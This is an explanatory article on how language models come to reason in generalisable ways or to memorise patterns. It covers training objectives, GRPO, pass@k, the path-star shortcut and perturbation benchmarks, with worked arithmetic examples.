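# Training language models to reason in ways that generalise instead of memorising patterns

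## What reasoning and memorisation mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, and then usually on worked solutions and its own attempts at problems, until it can answer questions in mathematics, programming and many other subjects. The model can reach a right answer in more than one way, and how it does so starts to matter when the questions no longer resemble the training data.

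Suppose two models have trained on every sum of two two-digit numbers, from 10 + 10 to 99 + 99, and both now get all 8,100 right. One has stored the answers in a table and looks them up. The other adds the digits column by column from the right, writing down the units and carrying the rest. If both are then given 347 + 285, the first has no entry for it and can at best return the answer to a sum that looks similar. The second computes 7 + 5 = 12, writes 2 and carries 1; then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, writes 3 and carries 1; then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which gives 632. A table for three-digit sums would need 810,000 entries, and each further digit would multiply that by a hundred, while the carrying procedure would stay the same.

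No two-digit sum could have revealed the difference, since both models score 100% on all of them.

### Memorisation, shortcuts and generalisable reasoning

Memorisation means answering by retrieving stored training content, so success depends on how close a question is to something in the training data. Generalisable reasoning means applying steps that stay valid on problems that differ from the training data. A model can instead learn a shortcut, a cue or rule that gives right answers on the training data but fails when conditions change.

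If none of the training sums needs a carry (23 + 45, 31 + 52), a model can learn the shortcut of adding each column and ignoring carries. This also works on new sums from the same source, but it gives 62 instead of 72 for 27 + 45. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies rules by how widely they work. Some fit only the training examples. Shortcuts also fit new examples from the same source but fail when the data change in a systematic way, while other rules continue to work. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a picture, and moons appear in the other two corners. Position, shape and the number of white pixels each separate the two perfectly. People would say that shape is the intended rule, but all three fit the pictures equally well.

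These categories are not sharply separated. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, defines memorisation only roughly, as learning that involves little generalisation, and acknowledges that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two. More exact definitions are useful because each picks out something different. According to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a learning algorithm has memorised the label of an example if the trained model gives that label but would be unlikely to give it had the example been missing from training. If 47 + 38 is removed from the training set, the table model can no longer give the answer, but the carrying model still gets 85.

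Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. They compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that stands in for the general pattern behind the data. For one item $x$, the memorised part is approximately

$$\text{mem}(x) \approx \log_2 \max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\, p(x\mid\theta)\} - \log_2 p(x\mid\theta),$$

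where $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a model assigns to the item. If the reference model gives a string a probability of 1/1024 and the trained model gives it 1/4, the trained model holds 8 bits about that string which the general pattern does not supply. One of their examples is a training item that states the value of 2 to the power of 100, a number with 31 digits. A model that reproduces it digit for digit looks like a clear case of memorisation. But a reference model that can do the arithmetic would also give those digits a high probability, and then almost nothing remains to count as memorised. The measure is only as good as the reference, of course: with a reference that cannot multiply, the same answer would count as memorised nearly in full.

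Whether a model needs to reason about a problem depends as much on its training as on the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that has practised on 3 school mathematics questions of some type and another that has practised on 10,000. The first may still have to work out its fourth question, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern to answer its 10,001st, even if the two questions are worded identically. The paper reserves "memorisation" for near-exact reproduction and uses "comprehension" for the middle ground, where associations survive a paraphrase but involve no step-by-step search. Real models probably mix all of these, with stored answers for common sums and some procedure for the rest, and the procedure may work up to eight digits and then fail. It is hard to tell from the outside which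 of them produced a given answer.

According to Nwadike and colleagues, reasoning is distinctive because each step, including the decision to stop, depends on the result of the previous one. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute for a single token, and a fifty-digit sum may need more. A model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, the text of intermediate steps before its answer. When adding, for example, it can write down a carry and read it back to compute the next column. A chain of thought is weak evidence of reasoning by itself, though, because a model can also reproduce a familiar-looking chain.

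Models need recall as well as reasoning. The model that adds by carrying has to know about a hundred facts such as 7 + 5 = 12 before it can add anything. Other questions require only recall. In one that Nwadike and colleagues take from a standard exam benchmark, the task is to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not produce it by reasoning. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* argues that good performance on new data may depend on memorising, because real data have a long tail of rare cases with too few examples of each for a pattern to emerge. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to combinations, where a model can use a memorised rare fact as one part of solving a problem that never appeared in training. Memorisation becomes a problem when a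 model uses a stored answer in place of steps that the new problem needs.

### How test problems can differ from training problems

A problem is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training problems, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from them. The term OOD is of little use without specifying how the problems differ. It also helps to specify which training data they differ from, because a problem may be unlike everything in a small fine-tuning set and still be common on the web pages used in earlier training. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, therefore classifies tests by the source of the distribution shift, where it occurs, and the type of generalisation under test. Five kinds of shift cover most of the evidence on reasoning, and addition can illustrate all of them.

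| Kind of shift | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or context | 27 + 45 | A shop has 27 lamps and orders 45 more. How many is that? |
| Greater length or depth | 27 + 45 | 8,316,402,775 + 964,038,118 |
| New combination of known skills | Adding numbers; reversing strings of digits | Reverse 27 and 45, then add the results |
| Changed rules | 27 + 45 in base 10 | 27 + 45 in base 9 |
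| New strategy | 1 + 2 + ... + 10, one term at a time | 1 + 2 + ... + 1,000,000,000 |

Rewording a problem does not change its solution, so in theory it is the mildest of the five changes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) classes it as a shift in format, alongside shifts in length and task.

Length and depth often increase together, but they are different quantities. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines length as the number of tokens in the full record of working a problem out, and depth as the greatest number of nested subproblems open at once. Adding fifty numbers in a row is long but shallow, while a short expression with several layers of nested brackets is deep. Complexity can also grow in other ways. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of generated mathematics problems, sets a cut-off on a complexity scale for each problem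 type, with training problems below it and test problems above it. For instance, models train on counting the rectangles inside an octagon and are tested on counting those inside a twelve-sided figure. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses a task in which a model sees a function's code and its output, a string of digits, and has to find inputs that produce that output. The training problems have outputs of four to six digits and require two solutions. The test problems have outputs of up to ten digits, require three to six solutions, or both.

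"New combination" covers two rather different demands. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, mean a task that is absent from training although every step in it is familiar. For example, a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by doing one and then the other. Sun and colleagues deliberately exclude problems that a model can solve by applying skills one after another, and want the skills to merge. In their example, the training problems cover the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial, and the test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. A model could pass the translation test and fail the polynomial one without any inconsistency, so readers need to know which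 definition a paper uses to interpret its results on "composition".

The changed-rule test comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which keeps the procedure for a task but changes the conditions under which it runs. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 7 + 5 is 13 (one nine and three units), and 27 + 45 is 73 instead of the habitual 72. The carrying procedure still works, but the stored single-digit sums do not, so the model has to work those out again. Wu and colleagues also run a simple check that the model has understood the new rule, such as asking which number follows 8. They assume only that base 9 is much rarer than base 10 in the training data, not that it is absent.

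For other problems, the familiar method is valid but impractical. A reasoning strategy is the general way a solution proceeds, and Pang and Wang distinguish two for their task. Derivation works backwards through the structure of the function, while enumeration proposes whole strings and tries them. With six digits there are a million strings to try, and each extra digit multiplies that number by ten. Sun and colleagues build pairs of problems in which the test calls for a different strategy from the one used in training. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's by going through the cases. In the test, it counts the words of length $n$ that can be formed from three letters when $n-1$ copies of each are available. Going through the cases quickly becomes tedious, and it is shorter to count every string and subtract the impossible ones.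 There are $3^n$ strings, and only the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times exceed the limit, so the answer is $3^n - 3$.

Several of these shifts make a problem harder as well as less familiar. If a model's accuracy falls on ten-digit sums, it may be relying on a stored table, or it may be following a sound procedure with a small chance of error at every column. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute a gap in accuracy between two versions of a task to over-reliance on the default rules only where the versions are about equally difficult.

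### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. As *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes it, the model starts from random parameters and learns to predict each token of a huge body of unlabelled text from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

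Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so the table model and the carrying model would have the same loss on a page of two-digit sums.

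Mid-training follows, using narrower and better data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training in which developers mix specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instructions, with general text. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The model is normally still trained to predict the next token. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the purposes of mid-training as improving mathematics, coding and reasoning and handling longer inputs, without losing general competence.

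Post-training begins, in many pipelines, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given worked solutions token by token. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write its loss as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $X$ is a question, $Y$ is a solution to it with $T$ tokens, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that it counts only the tokens of the solution. Each of those tokens counts equally, whether it is part of the decisive idea or of the word "therefore".

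Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions, only questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a complete attempt, known as a rollout, and the checker returns a reward $r(X,Y)$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, the checker runs a set of tests. The aim is to make the average reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid X)}\big[r(X,Y)\big].$$

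The outer average is over the questions in the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and the inner average is over the current model's rollouts for each question, so the solutions now come from the model itself. Some developers skip SFT and apply RLVR directly to the pretrained model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this zero-RL training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. "Base model" therefore means only the model before the post-training under discussion, and which model that is varies across papers.

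### Group-normalised advantages

The formula for $J$ gives the goal but no practical way to reach it. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, PPO, trained a second network of similar size to estimate how well the model should expect to do, and compared each attempt with that estimate. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and compares them with one another. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

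$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ then contributes the term

$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}},$$

and the model changes so as to increase the average of these terms,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} u_{i,t}\Big],$$

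where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$. The inner sum averages over the tokens of one attempt, the outer sum over the group, and $\mathbb{E}$ over the questions and the rollouts sampled for them. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout. It starts at 1 and moves as training proceeds. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer sets. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a good rollout earns nothing more once its probability has grown by a fifth, which prevents one lucky sample from changing the model drastically. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets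 the price of moving. Not everyone pays it: *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for one, leaves the term out.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes every token of the two correct attempts more probable and every token of the six wrong ones less probable. The positive and negative weights balance, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 before rounding. If only one attempt had been correct, it would have received +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this bias among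 the method's trade-offs. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Pang and Wang, like many others, filter out such groups.

The reward here is an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, so all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. An attempt that reached 632 by carrying and one that reached it by luck both get +1.73. A process reward scores the intermediate steps instead. In the *DeepSeekMath* version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in the same attempt can have different advantages.

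*DeepSeekMath* also describes SFT and GRPO with one formula. Both methods raise or lower the log-probability of tokens in some text, with a weight on each token. SFT trains on text from another source and gives every token a weight of 1, while GRPO trains on text the model generated and bases the weight on the advantage, which can be negative.

### Pass@k

Since a model samples its answers, it may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

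$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The score for a whole benchmark is the average of this over its problems, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out. Models with the same average can differ in which problems they solve and how reliably. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With more attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once rises towards 100% for the first model and stays at 50% for the second.

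Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. They draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ samples out of $n$. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. For the eight rollouts above and $k = 4$, 15 of the 70 possible choices contain none, so the estimate of pass@4 is 79%. Putting $p = 0.25$ into the simple formula would have given 68%.

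Yue and colleagues use pass@k with large $k$ to find which problems a model can solve at all, as opposed to those it solves reliably. However, a large $k$ also gives a model more chances to guess the answer. If the answers to an exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that picks one at random has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of about 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) concludes that the measure confounds ability with chance when $k$ is large, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32. To address guessing, Yue and colleagues read a sample of the chains of thought behind correct answers and include programming tasks, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. With those precautions a large $k$ seems defensible, though a score based only on short numerical answers may still reflect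 guessing.

A large rise in pass@1 does not necessarily mean that a model has gained a new ability. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, so its pass@1 is 2%. Someone who tried it once or twice would probably conclude that it cannot solve the problem. But its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. If reinforcement learning then raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 rises thirtyfold, even though the model could nearly always find a correct answer within 128 attempts before the training.

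## How next-token training comes to favour shortcuts

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct text before it, rather than from its own earlier output. This is called teacher forcing. In the line "347 + 285 = 632", for example, the model sees the correct 6 when it predicts the 3, even if it would have written a 5 there. Teacher forcing is efficient because the model can learn from every token of a text at once. But the early tokens of a correct answer can also serve as clues to the later ones, so a model may reach a low loss on most of an answer that it could not have produced alone.

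### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a small task to isolate this problem. It uses a path-star graph, which has one start node and several separate paths of equal length leading away from it. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then names the start and a goal, which is the end of one of the paths. The model must write the path from start to goal. Suppose that path is 4, 17, 62, 80, 9. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because each node after the start has only one edge leading into it. The edge into 9 comes from 80, the edge into 80 comes from 62, and so on back to 4.

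The loss rewards something simpler first. Say the graph has five paths, and the node labels run from 0 to 99. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the labels has a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.61 on each of the five tokens in the answer, or 23.0 in total. It can then improve as follows:

1. The start node is in the prompt, so the model learns to copy it.
2. To predict 62, the model sees the correct 17, finds the one edge that begins with 17 and copies its other end. The same lookup gives 80 and 9.
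3. To predict 17, the lookup gives five candidates, because five edges begin at the start node. The model can do no better than give each of them 20%, which leaves a loss of ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

At this point the loss has already fallen by 93%, and the model has not had to work out which path leads to the goal. To get the first step right more than 20% of the time, it would have to trace the path back from 9 to 17 inside the network, making three lookups in a row before writing anything. All three must be correct to lower the loss at all. If there were ten candidate operations for each lookup, only one combination in 1,000 would help. The model could have learned those backward lookups one at a time from the later tokens, but a token's influence on the parameters shrinks towards zero as its predicted probability approaches 1, and the forward lookup already predicts the later tokens with probability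 close to 1.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. They tested a small transformer (the standard architecture for language models), the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained each model on up to 200,000 graphs until it got all of them right, including the first step. On new graphs of the same shape, the models were about as accurate as choosing a path at random, which is 50% with two branches and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there. When they reversed the answers, so that each path ran from goal to start and every step was a lookup, even models without pretraining learned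 the task.

This shortcut is unusual because it fails on problems from the same source as the training data. The previous tokens come from a different place at test time than in training. More data of the same kind would not remove the shortcut, because the lookup would fit those graphs too.

### What later work found on this task

The original result has held up. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two paths, and accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% regardless of model size or the amount of data. Models do better when the training objective makes them predict further ahead. For example, a model trained with the objective in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) solved a five-branch graph.

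The interpretation has held up less well. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) kept next-token prediction and made small changes to the task. In one version, the goal could be any node on a path instead of always the last. In others, the path lengths varied, the training graphs were trees, or random tokens replaced some of the correct ones in the answer. Each change let models learn the task on small path-star graphs, but none kept working as the graphs grew. Several of the changes left the lookup shortcut available, so its presence cannot fully explain the original failure. Frydenlund's explanation is that the changes supply easier versions of the same problem, such as a goal two steps away, from which the model can build up to the full one.

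He also doubts that planning is the hard part. In one experiment, the model had to list each path's first and last nodes together. This required following every path but not choosing between them, yet the model learned the whole task in only 4 of 80 runs.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node on the right path. A small transformer trained from scratch could then learn the task when paths were three steps long, but not four. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven using examples in the prompt, with its hidden reasoning switched off. So the first step is hard to learn even without a shortcut, and vastly larger models manage only a few more steps. The models that learned five-step problems could also solve some eight-step ones, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps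 never got any model above guessing. The procedure therefore seems harder to find than to carry out. When Xu and colleagues instead trained a model to write out the path back from the goal, it solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

Together, these results support the claim that next-token prediction fails to teach planning when all the training problems have the same length, the earlier tokens of each answer reveal the later ones, and the model never sees the intermediate steps it needs before the first token. They do not support the broader claim that next-token prediction cannot teach planning at all.

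### Memorised fragments and probable answers

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) broke multiplication into a graph of small operations. For 7 × 49, these are 7 × 9 = 63 (write 3, carry 6), 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully written-out working did not fix the failure on larger problems.

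To see where the right answers came from, Dziri and colleagues took each intermediate result in a test problem, together with everything it depended on, and counted how often that fragment appeared in the training data. The fragments were considerably more common for problems the model got right. The researchers conclude that the model matches stored pieces of solutions instead of applying the general method. But this evidence is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier to compute. Stronger evidence comes from products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training. Of the model's correct answers to these, 82.3% had at least one error in the written working, which would be rare if the model relied on that working.

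Some digits of a product can also be found without the full procedure. The last digit of 347 × 285 depends only on 7 × 5 = 35, so it is 5. The leading digits, 3 and 2, place the product between 60,000 and about 120,000. The models had learned both kinds of pattern. The last-digit pattern holds for numbers of any length, but the leading-digit pattern is only approximate, so a wrong answer can look convincing at both ends and have errors in the middle.

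The other study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, uses the training objective to predict which errors a model should make. A model trained to predict text should be better at writing probable text than improbable text, even when the question has only one right answer. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same decoding steps work for sensible sentences and for jumbled words. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, according to the summary in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

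Bayes' rule shows how next-token training can favour shortcuts. The probability a model gives an answer is proportional to how well the answer fits the question, multiplied by how probable the answer is as text. Suppose the model has decoded a message imperfectly, so that the right string gets a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. If the wrong string is 100 times more probable as text, the weights are 0.9 and 10, and the right answer has a chance of only about 8%. If the right string is 100 times more probable instead, its chance is about 99.9%. Favouring probable text helps on ordinary text, where the more probable reading of a smudged sentence is usually correct, but it becomes a shortcut when the right answer is unusual.

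The multiplication weakness persists in newer models when they answer without a long chain of thought. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), such models did excellently on addition but very poorly on multiplication. Models that reasoned at length did much better but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy still falls as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits rises. That product is 36 for 347 × 285 and 18 for 300 × 205. The evidence for the cipher effect is older. The 51% and 13% figures are for GPT-4 and are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models.

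### How step errors compound

Falling accuracy on larger problems is not proof of fragment matching, since occasional slips in a sound procedure have the same effect. If each step is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and one error ruins the answer, then the chance of getting $n$ steps right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get 30 steps in a row right 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%. To get all 30 right 90% of the time, it needs about 99.65% accuracy per step. Small gains in per-step accuracy can therefore look like sudden new abilities on long problems.

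The formula assumes that the model never recovers from an error. Dziri and colleagues allow for recovery by adding a probability $c$ that a wrong state becomes right again at the next step. If $s_n$ is the chance of being right after $n$ steps, then

$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c.$$

As the number of steps grows, this bound approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. They assume that models recover from errors only by luck, which makes $c$ tiny and success on long problems very unlikely. But a model that checks its work could have a much larger $c$. With a 5% error rate and a 20% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, the limit is 0.2/0.25 = 80%, and the model would be at about 80% after 30 steps, compared with 21% if it never corrected errors. The argument therefore describes models that write straight through to an answer better than it describes those that go back over their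 working.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish compounding errors from the path-star failure. Errors compound while a model is writing, and a program that catches them and makes the model try again can fix this. In the path-star task, the model gets the first step wrong because it never learned how to choose that step.

### General mechanisms from the same objective

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looks inside four models (OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and two versions of Llama 3) to see how they add and subtract before any instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic. It finds separate pathways for the units, tens and hundreds, which a model would not need if it only looked up stored sums. The separation is surprising in three of the models, because they read a number such as 147 as one token, so the input doesn't split it into digits. The models learned to separate the digits through next-token training,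 and they got at least 98.5% of the simple sums right.

Multiplication looks messier. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, studied the errors that several small base models made on 16,991 problems. In the small Qwen models, wrong digits towards the right-hand end of the answer mostly matched the correct digits in being odd or even. Wrong digits towards the left-hand end tended to be off by one, as if the model had missed a carry. Models that recalled the answer to a similar problem would have no particular reason to make these errors. The pattern suggests that the models use a collection of partial heuristics, some of them general, and that they track whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than the digit itself.

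Path-finding provides similar evidence. Xu and colleagues examined attention in their small transformer, which is how strongly the model draws on each part of the input. When the model failed to learn the task with five branches, 20% of its attention to the edges fell on the correct path, the share expected if attention were spread evenly. When it succeeded with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the path back from the goal. The successful models seem to have learned the backward solution, although no example had shown it.

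The broadest study of this kind is by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. A network represents its input as long lists of numbers, or vectors. If it simply added up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks instead combine each item with its position, as a symbolic system would. They write the whole representation as

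$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for an item (cats), $r_i$ is the vector for its role (subject), $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift the result. They fit this equation to the network's own vectors, put the equation's output in their place, and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

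They applied this to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: short arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and three ways of transforming a sentence. When they replaced the problem's vectors at every layer, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. They could also edit one part of the representation. For example, given −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8 inside the network, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

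A network could pass these tests by storing a separate entry for every pairing of item and role. McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the equation without some of the pairings. For lists and sentences in several language models, it still predicted the missing pairings well above chance, so the models appear to use one scheme for combining items and roles. Those models included GPT-2-XL and Pythia-12b, which had only next-token training.

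This is strong evidence that next-token training produces more than stored text, but weaker evidence about reasoning. The equation describes how a model represents a problem but not how it computes the answer, and a model could represent 347 × 285 accurately and then apply a crude heuristic to it. The arithmetic problems were also short, with three numbers between −9 and 9.

### When a shortcut wins

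The same objective therefore produces lookups in one setting and digit-by-digit addition in another. Which one a model learns seems to depend on whether the shortcut is easier to learn than the general procedure, and whether the training data include examples where the shortcut fails.

Huang and colleagues varied the second of these by replacing the star with a binary tree, in which the path forks at every intermediate node. Knowing the previous correct node now leaves two candidates for the next one, so a model that relies on the lookup incurs some loss at every step. Models trained on next-token prediction had been stuck at 50% on the star, but they began to learn on the tree and improved with more data and larger sizes. Similarly, ignoring carries adds nothing to a model's loss until a sum such as 27 + 45 appears in the training data.

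A penalty is not enough if the general procedure is too hard to find. When the models of Xu and colleagues failed on deeper graphs, they had no shortcut available, and the small transformer memorised the training graphs. Here, too, training data that show the steps can make the procedure learnable. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove this for a search that tries one branch at a time and backs up at dead ends. A two-layer transformer can learn to carry out this search on graphs it has never seen, provided that it trains on suitably chosen step-by-step records of the search. The proof concerns a simplified network and carefully balanced data.

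One result does not fit the rule. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the edges of a single large path-star graph during training, instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. The models could then name the first step towards goals whose paths they had never seen in full, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and with up to 100% accuracy. They had arranged the nodes so that those on the same path lay close together, which turned a long chain of lookups into a single comparison. On very small graphs, a plain table of edges formed within two training steps, and the arrangement by distance took about 100. The more general structure replaced the table even though the table was easier to learn and fitted the data perfectly. This resembles delayed generalisation, where a model starts to solve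 new problems long after it has fitted the old ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues rule out several usual explanations, such as a shortage of capacity. They trace the effect in a simpler network to the way the loss shapes the vectors for the nodes, but leave the question open for transformers.

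## Tests that separate reasoning from recall

A model that recalls stored answers can score as well on an ordinary benchmark as one that works them out. To tell the two apart, evaluators change the questions, write new ones, or examine how the model reached its answers. The results depend heavily on what each test measures, and they can look contradictory. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a finding that accuracy collapses as puzzles get longer with gold medals won by the same broad class of models at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

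### Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details

A perturbation test changes a known problem and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions, and replaced the names and numbers in each with blanks, which they filled in 50 different ways. For example, if a shop has $x$ lamps and orders $y$ more, the solution is $x + y$ whatever the values. The researchers reported that accuracy fell consistently across 25 models, and concluded that the models did not really reason. In another version, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

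Those models date from 2024, and the conclusion has since weakened even for them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the models. A model that finds a template hard will probably miss many of its 50 variants, so the variants can't be treated as independent questions. The paper therefore used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 language models then showed a statistically significant change. For 5 of those 8, the change stopped being significant under all four alternative prompt formats tested.

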